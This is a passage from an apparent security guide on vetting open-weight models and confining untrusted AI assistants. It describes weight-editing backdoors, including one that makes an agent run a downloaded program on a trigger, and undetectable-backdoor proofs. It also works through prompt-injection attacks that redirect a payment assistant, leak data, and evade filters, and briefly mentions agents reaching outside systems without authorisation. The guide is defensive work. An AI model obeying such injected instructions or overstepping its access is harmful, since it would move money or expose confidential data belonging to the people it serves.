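An attacker who can edit a model's weights can plant a backdoor without any training data. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe targeted the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. In a controlled experiment, their attack, BadEngram, planted a lasting backdoor by altering about 0.02 per cent of the model's parameters. In a separate test, the companies confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

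Microsoft's Lazarus attack changes even less of the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that altering fewer than ten neurons (small calculating units inside the model) was enough. The researchers chose neurons that the model rarely uses, so its normal behaviour hardly changed. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test that altered ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. The model worked normally on a server repair for three turns. When the server returned a common error message, the model had the computer download and run an outside program. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher behind the attack, says that Anthropic's Claude worked out much of the technique, so future attackers may need less expertise than he has.

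Microsoft has not seen criminals use Lazarus. To use it, an attacker must first get write access to the weights, for example through a stolen account or poorly protected storage. This could happen inside the integrator's own organisation, so each server should repeat the signature check.

The table shows which of these backdoors an integrator could catch by checking the original developer's signature or comparing the weights with the original. The entries are judgements based on how each attack works.

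| Backdoor | What the attacker needs | Signature check | Comparison with the original weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 poisoned documents | Text that the developer will use for training | Passes | Impossible, because no clean original exists |
| MetaBackdoor | Access to fine-tuning data | Passes if the developer did the fine-tuning | Probably looks like normal fine-tuning |
| ProjectDiscovery's Qwen model | A copy to modify and republish | Fails or finds no signature | Shows a change, but not its purpose |
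| BadEngram | Write access to the weights | Fails | Shows a change confined to the memory |
| Lazarus | Write access to the weights | Fails | Shows large changes to a few neurons |

### What detection methods can find

If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one input in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary inputs has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and testing them at a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years.

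*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for backdoors in image classifiers. For each possible label, it calculates the smallest pattern that would make the model give that label to any image. Most labels need a large pattern, so if one needs only a few pixels in a corner, somebody has probably trained the model to respond to those pixels. The method works best for small, fixed triggers, and an attacker can avoid detection with a trigger that covers the whole image or depends on its content.

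Language models are harder to search because a trigger could be a phrase, a topic, a date or the length of the input. The MetaBackdoor team tried three representative defences, and each either missed the attack or caught it by accident. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) identified several properties of backdoors that a scanner for open-weight models could look for, and presented them as groundwork for a practical tool.

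Comparing two sets of weights is more promising when somebody has altered a known model. Normal fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to compare every version with its declared base model, before deployment and after each update. Its researchers found that advanced AI agents can spot unusual changes in the weights if asked to look, but need the original model for comparison to do so reliably. An attacker who knows about this check could try to spread the change over more weights, so the method, like any other defence, needs testing against attackers who adapt to it.

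Papailiopoulos acknowledges that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". If a scanner finds a backdoor, the integrator has good reason to reject the model, but a scan that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of backdoor the scanner can recognise.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners would not remove this limit entirely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a company paid to train a classifier can plant a backdoor that the customer has no efficient way to detect. An efficient test is one whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

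Their more general result applies to a customer who can only query the model. The company adds a hidden check to an honest classifier that looks for a valid digital signature in the small details of each input. If the check finds one, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the honest version. To see any difference, the customer would have to submit an input with a valid signature, which they would need to forge without the private key. The proof therefore holds if nobody can forge the signatures. It applies to any classifier, but somebody who examined the model's internal structure might notice the check.

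The other result covers a customer who can read all the weights and the training data. The company trains the model by the normal method but secretly chooses the random numbers that the method uses. The model looks honest, yet anyone who knows the secret can change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. Telling this model from an honest one is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. But the proof covers only certain simple learning methods, chiefly one that computes random features of the input and trains a single layer on top. Nobody has extended it to the large language models that integrators download.

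The theorem therefore rules out a general scanner that could certify any model as clean, but it doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable, or that the ones in the experiments above are. It assumes that the customer has no honest copy for comparison and no control over the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a customer can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it, by averaging the model's answers over slightly altered inputs, much as randomised smoothing does. This works only if the trigger is a small enough change to the input.

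### Provenance before behaviour

Given these limits, the joint paper that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026 advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior" when dealing with tampering, according to Help Net Security. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced the paper as a guide to the risks of open-weight models, with a shared classification of risks, evaluations and controls. The classification contains 30 types of risk in five categories.

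The order makes sense because a behaviour test applies only to the copy somebody tested, and so does a published score. In December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of evaluation tools developed with Microsoft and other partners. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* adds that the two companies' classification is now part of a public safety leaderboard. A good score there does not apply to a modified copy that somebody else uploaded under a similar name, which may have lost some of the original's safeguards.

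Both companies distribute models and sell the means to run them, and NVIDIA signs its own, so they benefit if customers insist on signatures, though their argument doesn't depend on this. Provenance protects only against changes made after a model's release. If the supplier is dishonest or careless, a signature only identifies who is responsible. The F5 Labs researchers point out that suppliers of open-weight models mostly do not disclose their training data, and that customers have no guarantee that the training was free of interference.

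The next table applies the advice to common situations. The actions it lists are judgement calls, and an integrator with a sensitive product may want to be stricter.

| What the integrator finds | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| The signature or a hash doesn't match | Reject the files and tell the supplier |
| The supplier doesn't sign its models | Download from its official account, record the hashes and list the model's integrity as an open risk |
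| An unknown person has modified a well-known model | Use the original, or repeat the modification on a verified copy |
| A known company has fine-tuned the model | Verify its signature, ask for the hash of the base model and compare the weights |
| The weights are available only as pickle | Convert them on an isolated machine |
| Every check succeeds | Begin the behaviour tests, and still assume that a backdoor may remain |

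The paper also advises companies to keep watching after deployment for new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, and newly reported vulnerabilities. Corrected weights may take a long time to arrive, so companies need to be able to change the controls around the model quickly.

### Where attackers have struck so far

The backdoors described above are all demonstrations by researchers. Most recorded attacks on the AI supply chain have used ordinary malicious software. In the Ultralytics attack, criminals added hidden cryptocurrency miners to a popular package for computer-vision models. In early 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models. That version stole passwords and keys for cloud accounts. The hundred malicious models on Hugging Face also carried hostile code in their files rather than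 hidden behaviour in their weights.

Tools for AI developers are now a target as well. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered version of Anthropic's coding extension that gave attackers lasting access to developers' computers. It was available to users of the Cursor editor for about 11 hours in October 2026 and affected at most 5,000 of them. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* reports on an unofficial tool for OpenAI's Codex that worked as advertised for about a month and then began to steal login tokens. Only the packaged version contained the malicious code, so a developer who read the public source would have found nothing wrong. A provenance record linking the package to its source could have exposed the mismatch.

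Developers also often report security problems in ordinary software. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 312,868 security discussions from Hugging Face and GitHub and analysed a sample of 753. Incompatible software packages and unsafe file loading were among the most frequent problems. The study counts accidents as well as attacks, so it doesn't measure what attackers prefer. The researchers also found that problems in models and data often had no concrete solution, whereas a developer can usually replace a bad package.

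An integrator has a lot of this software to protect. Cesarano and Monperrus found that 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems together depend on 11,508 packages. A criminal who wants passwords can attack any of these packages, and will probably find that easier than training a backdoor into a model and waiting for someone to use it.

However, the record may understate attacks on weights. Developers noticed the Ultralytics attack by detecting the mining on their machines. A backdoor in a CV-scoring model would leave only a few undeserved high scores, which nobody may investigate. The lack of known cases is therefore reasonable evidence that such attacks are not yet common, but poor evidence that none has happened. Because these attacks cost little, there is also little reason to expect them to stay rare.

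For most integrators, this is a reason to secure the ordinary software first. They can pin the version of every package, verify its hash and delay new releases for a few days unless a release repairs a serious flaw. Such a delay would have blocked the tampered Claude Code extension. Verifying a model's signature and loading it in isolation take little extra effort, so both are worth doing. A long search for hidden triggers is harder to justify unless the model will make sensitive decisions or the integrator has a specific reason to suspect it. Spending that time on restricting what the model can reach usually gives more protection.

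## Limiting what an untrusted model can read, output and do

A model that passes every check on its origin can still follow a hidden instruction, so the integrator has to limit what happens next. ANSSI and BSI offer six principles for this in their joint paper on zero trust, which first appeared in August 2025, when Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reported on it:

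1. Authentication and authorisation: establish who is making a request and what they may do.
2. Input and output restrictions: limit what reaches the model and what leaves it.
3. Sandboxing: run components in isolation, so that a break-in to one does not spread.
4. Monitoring, reporting and controlling: record what the system does and be ready to intervene.
5. Threat intelligence: follow the attacks that other organisations report.
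6. Awareness: teach staff and users how such systems can go wrong.

The principles apply to the application around the model. They are voluntary and don't prescribe specific technologies, so an integrator must choose the mechanisms. Threat intelligence and awareness help with that choice. For example, an integrator who reads a report of instructions hidden in calendar invitations can decide to treat calendars as untrusted.

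BSI gave more practical advice in November 2025 in a guide to evasion attacks, a term it also uses for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The guide is for organisations that run a model somebody else trained. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), BSI collected the countermeasures from public sources and verified that existing tools or software libraries contain them. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* quotes BSI's warning that there is "no single bullet proof solution".

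*Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025) quotes BSI's announcement that the countermeasures "can make attacks more difficult or reduce potential damage". Integrators should distinguish these two effects, because a more persistent attacker may get past a control that makes manipulation less likely, and a control that limits the damage still works after the model has obeyed the attacker.

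Hussain's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a summary on a technology company's blog, lists three measures in BSI's suggested baseline. The integrator minimizes the actions the model can trigger, labels data and records the reasons for actions, and uses structured prompts that separate instructions from data. Structured prompts make manipulation less likely and labels help people trace what happened, but only the limit on actions restrains a model that an attacker has already manipulated.

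### One request and three ways to abuse it

Suppose a company builds an office assistant on Postbox, the fictional email model from the example documentation, and connects it to the company's mailboxes, shared files and payment system. Ana, who works in accounts, asks it to pay today's invoice from Keller, a catering firm, and to email Keller a confirmation. The assistant has to find the email, read the invoice, extract the amount and account number, make the payment and write the confirmation.

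An attacker has sent Ana a false invoice in Keller's name. It could cause harm in three ways:

- An extra action: hidden text tells the assistant to forward the salary file to an outside address.
- A changed detail: the money goes to the attacker's account.
- A leak inside a permitted action: the confirmation, which goes to the attacker, contains confidential figures.

An attacker can change the account number without a hidden instruction by putting their own number on the false invoice. The table gives a judgement of how each control affects the three attacks.

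| Control | Extra action | Changed account number | Leak in the confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input filter | Less likely | Little effect if the invoice contains no instruction | Less likely |
| Authorisation with Ana's rights | Blocked if Ana can't open the salary file | Not blocked | Limited to what Ana can read |
| Removing privileges after outside text | Blocked | The payment waits for approval | Blocked if the email also waits for approval |
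| Planning before reading | Blocked | Blocked only if software tracks where the number came from | Limited to data that the plan uses |
| Output validation | Blocked if the address is not on a permitted list | Blocked if software compares the number with company records | Caught only if software recognises the figures |
| Sandbox and connection limits | Stops an upload, but not an email | Not blocked | Not blocked |
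| Human approval | Blocked if the person notices | Blocked if the person notices | Blocked if the person notices |

Only the input filter makes manipulation less likely. The other controls limit what a manipulated model can do, and most of them still allow at least one of the attacks.

### Filtering what the model reads

An input filter examines each email, file or web page before the assistant's model reads it. Some filters are classifiers that block suspicious text. Others use a second language model to rewrite the text, leaving out any instructions it finds.

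Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a rewriting filter on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and travel tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant's model. Attacks succeeded in 58 per cent of cases without the filter and in none with it. When there was no attack, the filter reduced the share of tasks the assistant completed from 83 to 74 per cent. Under attack, it raised that share from 50 to 69 per cent, because it kept the assistant working on the user's task. The filter also increased output tokens to about 2.7 times the original number, which adds to the integrator's bill.

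All the attacks in this test had fixed wording. The researchers then attacked AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks in three stages, moving to a harder stage only where the easier one had failed. They compared their filter with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find suspicious passages and then removes them. The table shows the share of cases in which an attack had succeeded by the end of each stage.

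| Stage | Rewriting filter | PromptArmor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known attacks with fixed wording | 0% | 8% |
| Instructions disguised as harmless data, sometimes beside an obvious decoy | 12.5% | 72% |
| A language model that knows the defence and revises the attack over 10 rounds | 30% | 75.5% |

A filter that looked perfect let through 30 per cent of the attacks once the attacker could adapt. Other attackers may succeed more often, because the researchers tested their own filter on one set of tasks with one attack method.

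A poor benchmark can exaggerate a danger as well as hide one, and this affects some of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' other results. On Agent Security Bench, attacks still succeeded 16 per cent of the time with the filter on, although they claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks in their abstract. They attribute this to the benchmark, which forces the attacker's tools into the assistant's selection. When they stopped forcing those tools in, the attack success rate against GPT-4o without any defence fell from 74 to 9 per cent.

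*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in other filters. The attacker didn't know which defence was in place and learned only whether an attempt had worked. After six rounds of revision, its success rate against the PIGuard classifier rose from 0 to 28 per cent on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard and a similar classifier also cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless content the assistant needed.

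Filters work especially badly when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues sorted requests into three kinds: those that specify everything, those that name the action but leave details such as the amount to a document, and those that leave even the action to a document, such as "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the revised attacks succeeded in 17 per cent of cases of the first kind, 31 per cent of the second and 54 per cent of the third, though the last figure comes from only 24 cases. The rate rises because, when the user has told the assistant to do whatever a document says, an attacker's entry in that document can look like any other, so the filter has nothing unusual to detect.

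Ana's request is of the middle kind, since the amount and account number come from the invoice. The assistant's interface could make the request more specific by having her choose Keller from a list of known payees, so that the invoice no longer determines who receives the money.

Filters are still worth having because they stop low-effort attacks and can be easy to add. But the integrator should not treat a filter as a reason to give the assistant more access.

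### Checking each action against the user's rights

If the false invoice gets past the filter, the model may ask to open the salary file. This request goes to the enforcement point outside the model, which should allow an action only if three conditions hold:

1. Ana could perform it herself.
2. The company permits the assistant to perform it for anyone.
3. The current task requires it.

The first condition fails if the assistant works through a single account that can open everybody's files. The file store then receives the request under the assistant's account instead of Ana's, and returns documents she could not open herself. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes this problem in many current systems. The user signs in to the application, but the agents and tools behind it use separate sign-in systems, so the tool that acts doesn't receive the user's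 identity or the limits on what the user delegated.

To prevent this, the integrator can issue a short-lived credential for each session that identifies both Ana and the assistant and lists the permitted operations. Every tool checks the credential before acting. AWS's *Design principles* recommends giving each agent its own identity, minimum privileges and credentials limited to the session. It also says that the agent is not a trust boundary, so a tool should not accept a request merely because it comes from the company's assistant.

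The same check has to apply to what the model reads. If the assistant searches a document store, the software should pass the model text only from documents Ana is allowed to open. Instructing the model to keep the other documents secret would be much weaker, because an attacker could get the model to repeat anything in its prompt.

The first condition alone won't protect the salary file if Ana's job gives her access to it. The third condition might, since paying a caterer doesn't require salary data, but somebody has to define what each task requires. The integrator can write fixed rules for common tasks. For less predictable ones, some systems derive a policy from the user's request, but that policy may be too narrow. Ma and colleagues tested Progent, which does this. On AgentDojo, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's task completion rate by only a few percentage points. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with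 more open-ended tasks, the completion rate fell from 47 to 7 per cent.

A policy also gives less protection if a language model helps to enforce it while reading untrusted text, a weakness that rules enforced by ordinary software don't have. DRIFT, another system in the study, restricts tool calls but also has a model judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. Revised attacks at least doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on all five models, although the rate never exceeded 9 per cent on AgentDojo.

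The enforcement point should record each decision, with the identity, target and outcome, in storage the agent can't modify, as OWASP's *Input threats* advises. Otherwise, a manipulated agent with access to the logs could erase the evidence.

### Removing privileges after the model reads outside text

Ana's rights don't change during the task, but the assistant becomes less trustworthy when it opens the invoice. NCC Group concludes that the functions a model can use should change with the data it has received. The enforcement point can do this by marking the session as soon as the assistant opens anything an outsider could have written. From then on, the assistant can't open the salary file or write to a new address, and any payment needs approval.

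If the assistant read confidential files before it opened the invoice, blocking access to them comes too late, because their contents are already in the prompt. The enforcement point then has to restrict the ways the assistant can send data out, such as email and web requests.

The main drawback is that much useful work comes after reading outside text. Ana wants the assistant to read an invoice and then pay it, which it couldn't do if a rule removed the payment tool completely. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more permissive approach, in which an agent can keep processing untrusted data but software blocks particular dangerous uses of it. For example, the assistant could still save the invoice and prepare the payment, but not send the money.

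In a long session, the assistant will eventually read outside content, and it then works with reduced privileges until the session ends. Starting a new session for each task avoids this, as long as the assistant's memory doesn't carry the attacker's text into the new one. AWS therefore recommends dividing memory, tools and communication channels along trust boundaries. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection Resilient LLMs* similarly combines context-dependent access rules with *microsegmentation*, which divides a system into small parts with controlled connections between them.

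This control fails if the integrator treats a source as internal when outsiders can write to it. Calendars are a common example because anyone may be able to send an invitation. The Decoder mentions a study in which Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry. The integrator should classify each source by who can write to it rather than by where the company stores it.

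### Separating planning from reading

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the stricter rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six designs that do less but are easier to secure.

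| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model turns a request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the result | Influence the choice, if the attacker controls the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no; another component combines the answers | Falsify the answer about one document |
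| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans; a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt the text or values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt after turning it into a query, so the prompt can't affect the wording of the answer | Influence the query |

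The CV-scoring system could use map-reduce, in which a separate model call reads each CV and can return only a score. Hidden text in one CV could still raise that candidate's score, but it couldn't lower anyone else's.

With plan then execute, Ana's assistant would commit to reading the email, making one payment and sending one message, so the hidden text couldn't add a fourth step to forward the salary file. But a fixed plan can still be unsafe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that is only allowed to find and move files, which an attacker could use to find confidential files and copy them to a public network drive. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) therefore describes systems in which software checks the plan against security policies before any of it runs.

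Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with ten case studies. For measurements, an integrator can look at CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. CaMeL combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with labels on data. Following the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it would handle Ana's request like this:

1. The privileged model sees only Ana's request and writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, pays, and sends a confirmation.
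2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount and account number. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores both values with labels that record where they came from. The privileged model doesn't read the invoice.
5. Before the payment, a policy examines the requested action, its details and their labels, and allows or denies it.

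The policy could require that an account number come from Ana or from the company's records. It would block the payment to the attacker because the number is labeled as coming from an outside email. Without such a rule, the program would follow its plan and still pay the attacker's account.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this kind of design mathematically. Since the plan is fixed, an injection can't add an action, but it can falsify an answer that the plan then uses. In one example where data isn't labelled, an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. Labels and a policy prevent this leak, but they can miss a less direct one. Suppose the plan sends one message if an answer is 1 and a different message if it isn't. An injection can make the answer 1 exactly when a secret value is 1. Anyone who sees which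 message was sent then learns whether the secret value is 1, even though no labelled data left the system.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds similar gaps in CaMeL and in FIDES, another system that tracks data and separates planning from reading. If secret data causes a program to skip a branch, CaMeL may not label the affected values. The paper concludes that neither system gives a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents write. An integrator can reduce the risk by forbidding plans that use confidential data to choose between outgoing messages.

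### What separation costs, and its successors in 2026

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. The table gives some of their AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini, rounded. The last column is the share of tasks the assistant completed when nobody attacked it.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Revised attack succeeded | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59% | 52% | 67% |
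| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 28% | 44% |
| DataFilter (rewriting filter) | 13% | 33% | 65% |
| Progent (policy on tool calls) | 8% | 8% | 63% |
| DRIFT (restricted plan and a judging model) | 3% | 6% | 49% |
| CaMeL (separation and labels) | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| ROPE (labels) | 6% | 4% | 60% |

CaMeL gave the best protection but made the assistant much less useful. Across the five models, no more than 1.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against it, but the share of tasks completed fell by 25 to 51 percentage points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite better results published by CaMeL's developers, who reported that with GPT-4o no attack succeeded and the assistant completed 54 per cent of its tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results of some rival defences, including CaMeL. In their own test, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens as an unprotected assistant and took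 2.5 times as long as the rewriting filter.

Ma and colleagues' results don't fit well with two more positive accounts of CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss in task performance comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable. In Ma and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89 per cent of tasks without a defence, more than any of the other four models, but only 39 per cent with CaMeL, so a generally stronger model won't necessarily lose less performance.

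Whether CaMeL is worth using also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 70 per cent of its tasks without a defence and 40 per cent with CaMeL, while the revised attack's success rate fell only from 1.8 to 0.5 per cent. That gain in security doesn't justify the lost tasks if the assistant can only draft text. CaMeL may still be reasonable for an assistant that makes payments, because an attacker with more than six rounds might find a way past the model's own resistance, whereas CaMeL's limit on added actions doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

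ROPE, published in August 2026, also tracks where data came from. It allows an action to include a sensitive detail only if that detail can be traced to the user. It lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo and about 3 on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, but by 12 on AgentDyn with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in none of AgentDojo's banking tasks but in at least 11 per cent of the workplace-messaging cases, so an integrator should ask for results on tasks like its own. Four of ROPE's five developers also worked on *AutoDojo*, and these figures still need independent confirmation.

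*CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL with *temporal logic*, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. For example, a rule might require somebody to approve a payment before it is made. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers systems of several cooperating agents. Even if each agent keeps its own planner away from untrusted text, a message from another agent can bring that text in, so agents have to send the labels with the message.

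These designs suit tasks whose steps are known in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think most email and calendar requests qualify, because which actions to take seldom depends on untrusted data. A request to do everything on a to-do list doesn't qualify, because nobody can plan the actions before reading the list. In that case, the integrator can have the assistant read the list, propose a plan, and wait for the user to approve it.

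### Validating outputs

Output validation checks what the model produces before another program or person uses it. The strictest form permits only a few possible answers. For example, the model that reads Keller's invoice could return only an amount, a currency and an account number, each in a fixed format. A field that accepts only digits can't hold a hidden instruction, but it can still hold a false account number, so the software also has to compare the number with the one in the company's records.

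Unless the company uses a template, the confirmation email has to be free text, which is harder to check. The attacker could hide confidential figures in it using characters that don't appear on the screen. Software can remove these characters, but it can't detect every confidential fact the model has reworded. A template containing only the payee, the amount and the date would prevent this leak, but the email would sound stiffer.

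The assistant's answers to Ana can also leak data. If the chat window displays pictures from the internet, a manipulated model can add a picture whose web address contains the confidential figures. When Ana's computer loads the picture, it sends the figures to the attacker's server. The application should therefore not load pictures from the internet, and it should ask Ana before opening a link the model wrote.

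Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a second model that removes unnecessary information from tool calls. Used alone, it lowered the attack success rate from 58 to 18 per cent, but it also lowered the share of tasks the assistant completed from 83 to 70 per cent. When they combined it with the rewriting filter, the assistant completed only 58 per cent of its tasks, and no attack succeeded, which was also true of the filter alone. The second model sometimes deleted details the task needed. If the integrator can define a fixed template or permitted list, that takes less computation than running a second model.

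### Sandboxing and outgoing connections

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where a program can reach only what someone has deliberately made available. Ana's assistant should open the invoice file in a sandbox, because a malicious file may attack the program that reads it. The assistant should also use a sandbox to run any code it writes. The sandbox should contain no stored passwords, have limits on time and memory, and be deleted after the task.

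Hostile code in a sandbox can still send out any data it finds unless its connections are limited. The integrator should block all outgoing connections by default and permit only the addresses that a task needs, through software that records each connection. Ana's task needs connections to the payment system and the mail server, but the software that reads the invoice needs none.

Isolation usually makes a model only slightly less useful when it has few tools and those tools connect to few destinations. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that isolation doesn't reduce the usefulness of an agent that analyses databases with its own code. An assistant that researches on the open web is harder to confine, because nobody can list every address in advance. The integrator can put web research in one sandbox without company data, and keep the data in another without web access.

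A model can still misuse the connections its sandbox permits. The database agent can reveal confidential records in a chart, and Ana's assistant can send them by email. A permitted address may also accept uploads from anyone, as many file-sharing services do. The integrator may also configure the sandbox incorrectly, for instance by blocking web traffic but leaving another type of connection open. AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation in 2026, so an integrator has to verify that its isolation works before relying on it. A simple check is to run a harmless program inside the sandbox and have it try to contact a test server and read a file it should not be able to see.

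### Human approval

BSI's guide recommends that the user explicitly confirm an action before the system executes it, according to Paganini. A person can notice problems that no rule covers, such as an invoice from a caterer the company stopped using last year.

If an assistant asks for approval 200 times a day and each decision takes 15 seconds, somebody spends 50 minutes a day on them and will probably soon start approving without reading. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that reviewing an email is much harder through a voice interface than on a screen. The assistant should therefore ask only about consequential actions, such as payments to new accounts, deletions, and messages that leave the company.

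Exempting internal emails from the definition of "consequential" is risky, even though they can't carry data out of the company. An attacker could use one to ask Ana's colleague, in her name, to approve a transfer or ignore a security alert.

The approval screen should get its information from the enforcement point. A manipulated model could describe a transfer to the attacker as "payment to Keller", and Ana would approve it. The screen should show the actual account number and indicate that it came from an outside email and that the company has never paid it before. If Ana wants to check, she should call Keller on the number in the company's records, not the one on the invoice.

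Even a careful reviewer will miss some attacks. Data hidden in invisible characters doesn't appear on the screen, and a technical command can look harmless to a non-programmer. Human approval works best after other controls have blocked the obviously forbidden actions, leaving only a few unusual ones to review.

### Controls for predictive models

A classifier or forecasting model has no tools to restrict or plan to protect. Its output causes harm when a person or another program acts on it. BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) covers methods for verifying neural networks and defences that make them harder to attack. The controls below assume those defences have failed.

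*Range checks* reject impossible or implausible values before the model uses them. In an oil processing plant, software can reject a temperature that no part of the plant could reach, or one that rises by 40 degrees in a second when the equipment can't heat up that fast. Range checks need few resources and are easy to understand, but they can trigger false alarms during genuine emergencies, when readings are extreme. The software should therefore report rejected readings to an operator. An attacker can also stay within the limits, for example by raising a false reading slowly.

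*Independent sensors* force the attacker to manipulate several measurements. Suppose three pressure sensors each independently give a false alarm in 1 per cent of hours. If any single sensor can stop the plant, false alarms stop it in about 3 per cent of hours. If two must agree, this falls to about 0.03 per cent, but an attacker who silences two sensors can hide a real danger. The extra sensors cost money, and they add little security if all three send their readings through the same network, because an intruder there can change them all. At least one sensor should have a separate connection to a shutdown mechanism that doesn't involve the model.

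A *second decision rule* judges the same case by a different method. For example, a bank that uses a fraud-scoring model could also hold every large payment made to a new recipient within a day of a password change, whatever the score. Suppose the model misses 20 per cent of fraudulent payments and the rule misses 30 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, 6 per cent get past both, but if criminals design their payments to avoid both, 20 per cent or more may get through. A second model trained on the same data is a poor choice because an attack on one often works on the other. A second rule also delays some honest customers.

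*Fallback to a person* handles cases in which the model is uncertain, a range check fails or the two rules disagree. The integrator has to employ enough reviewers. If a bank processes 100,000 payments a day and sends 0.5 per cent of them to a person, at three minutes each, the reviews take 25 hours of work a day. An attacker can also create many doubtful cases so that the reviewers hurry or the real attack waits in a long queue.

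Reviewers should see the underlying facts before the model's score, because a confident score may influence their judgement. The integrator also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is available. Holding a payment or stopping a machine is usually the safer default, but an attacker who can trigger these holds or stops at will can shut down the business. A plant may therefore need a slower, safe operating mode that doesn't rely on the model, and a bank could let small payments through and hold the rest.

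## Testing the assembled system, estimating remaining risk and retesting after changes

After adding controls, an integrator still has to test how well they work with the model. The supplier's test results can't replace this testing, because the supplier ran its attacks on a different system. The integrator has since added its own instructions, data, tools and filters, each of which changes what an attacker can try and what a successful attack can do.

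An integrator's product is sometimes at less risk than the system the supplier tested. A product that only sorts support tickets, for example, has fewer capabilities for an attacker to exploit than a browser assistant. But many integrators add more risk than they remove. An instruction such as "do whatever the customer asks" makes the model more likely to follow instructions hidden in the text it reads, and a payment tool lets an attacker use those instructions to move money.

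The same model can also behave differently in two of its supplier's own products. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots that reinforce users' delusions, compared ChatGPT's chat window with the API for the same models. It found large differences in behaviour, although OpenAI presents the two as identical or very close. The study used few conversations and no attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about security.

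### Reproduce, attack, then remove the model

The integrator should begin by reproducing one of the supplier's results. It picks a test whose attacks and grader the supplier has shared, configures the model as documented, and leaves out its own instructions and filters. Suppose the supplier reported no successful attacks in 300 attempts and the integrator gets five in 100. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a test of 100 attempts would produce five or more successes only about 0.3 per cent of the time. The version, a setting, a filter or the grader probably differs, and the integrator can't apply the supplier's other figures to its own copy until it knows which.

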